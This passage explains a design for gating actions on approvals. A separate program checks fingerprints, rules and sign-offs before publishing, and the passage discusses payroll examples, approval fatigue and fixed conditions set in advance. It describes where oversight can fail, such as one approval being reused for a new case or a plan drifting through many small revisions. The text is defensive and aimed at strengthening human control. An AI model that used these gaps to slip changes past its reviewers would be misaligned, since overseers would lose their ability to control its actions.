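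A separate program holds the password needed to publish. Before using it, the program checks that the item still matches its fingerprint, that the rules haven't changed, and that the work actually went through the required approval. If anything has changed, the program blocks the action. Someone may apply an earlier decision to a new case only if the relevant facts match and the original reviewer's authority is still valid, and the system must write a new record each time. This would stop a reviewer from treating permission for one payment as permission for the next.

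In tests, the part that checks whether a plan includes the necessary approvals accepted sound artificial plans and rejected plans with a missing approval, the wrong type of approval or an unprotected path. The researchers also reconstructed decisions from 271,035 records of code review, translation and writing assistance. Where the original records contained fingerprints, the reconstruction reproduced them. These tests show that the checks can work on real records, but they do not compare the design with an approval system in use or measure how much drift it would prevent.

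Someone who carries out advice by hand has no such program between the advice and the action. In some cases another organisation could fill that role. For example, the payroll company's bank could refuse any payment file that differs from the one a manager signed.

Even if every action matched what the managers had approved, the overlap between the two payroll systems could still gradually disappear. The managers could approve every revision, and each approval would be valid for the text they saw. Requiring new approval for each small change might make the problem worse, because people who are asked to approve too often tend to stop reading.

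The managers can instead set a few conditions at the start that no revision may change without going back to everyone who approved the original plan. They might require a manager's signature on every payment, and two correct paydays on the new system before the old one closes. The advisor could then revise the other instructions freely, and the staff would only have to check each new version against the conditions. This works for dangers the managers foresaw. For others, they still depend on someone at a checkpoint noticing that the plan has changed in a way that matters.
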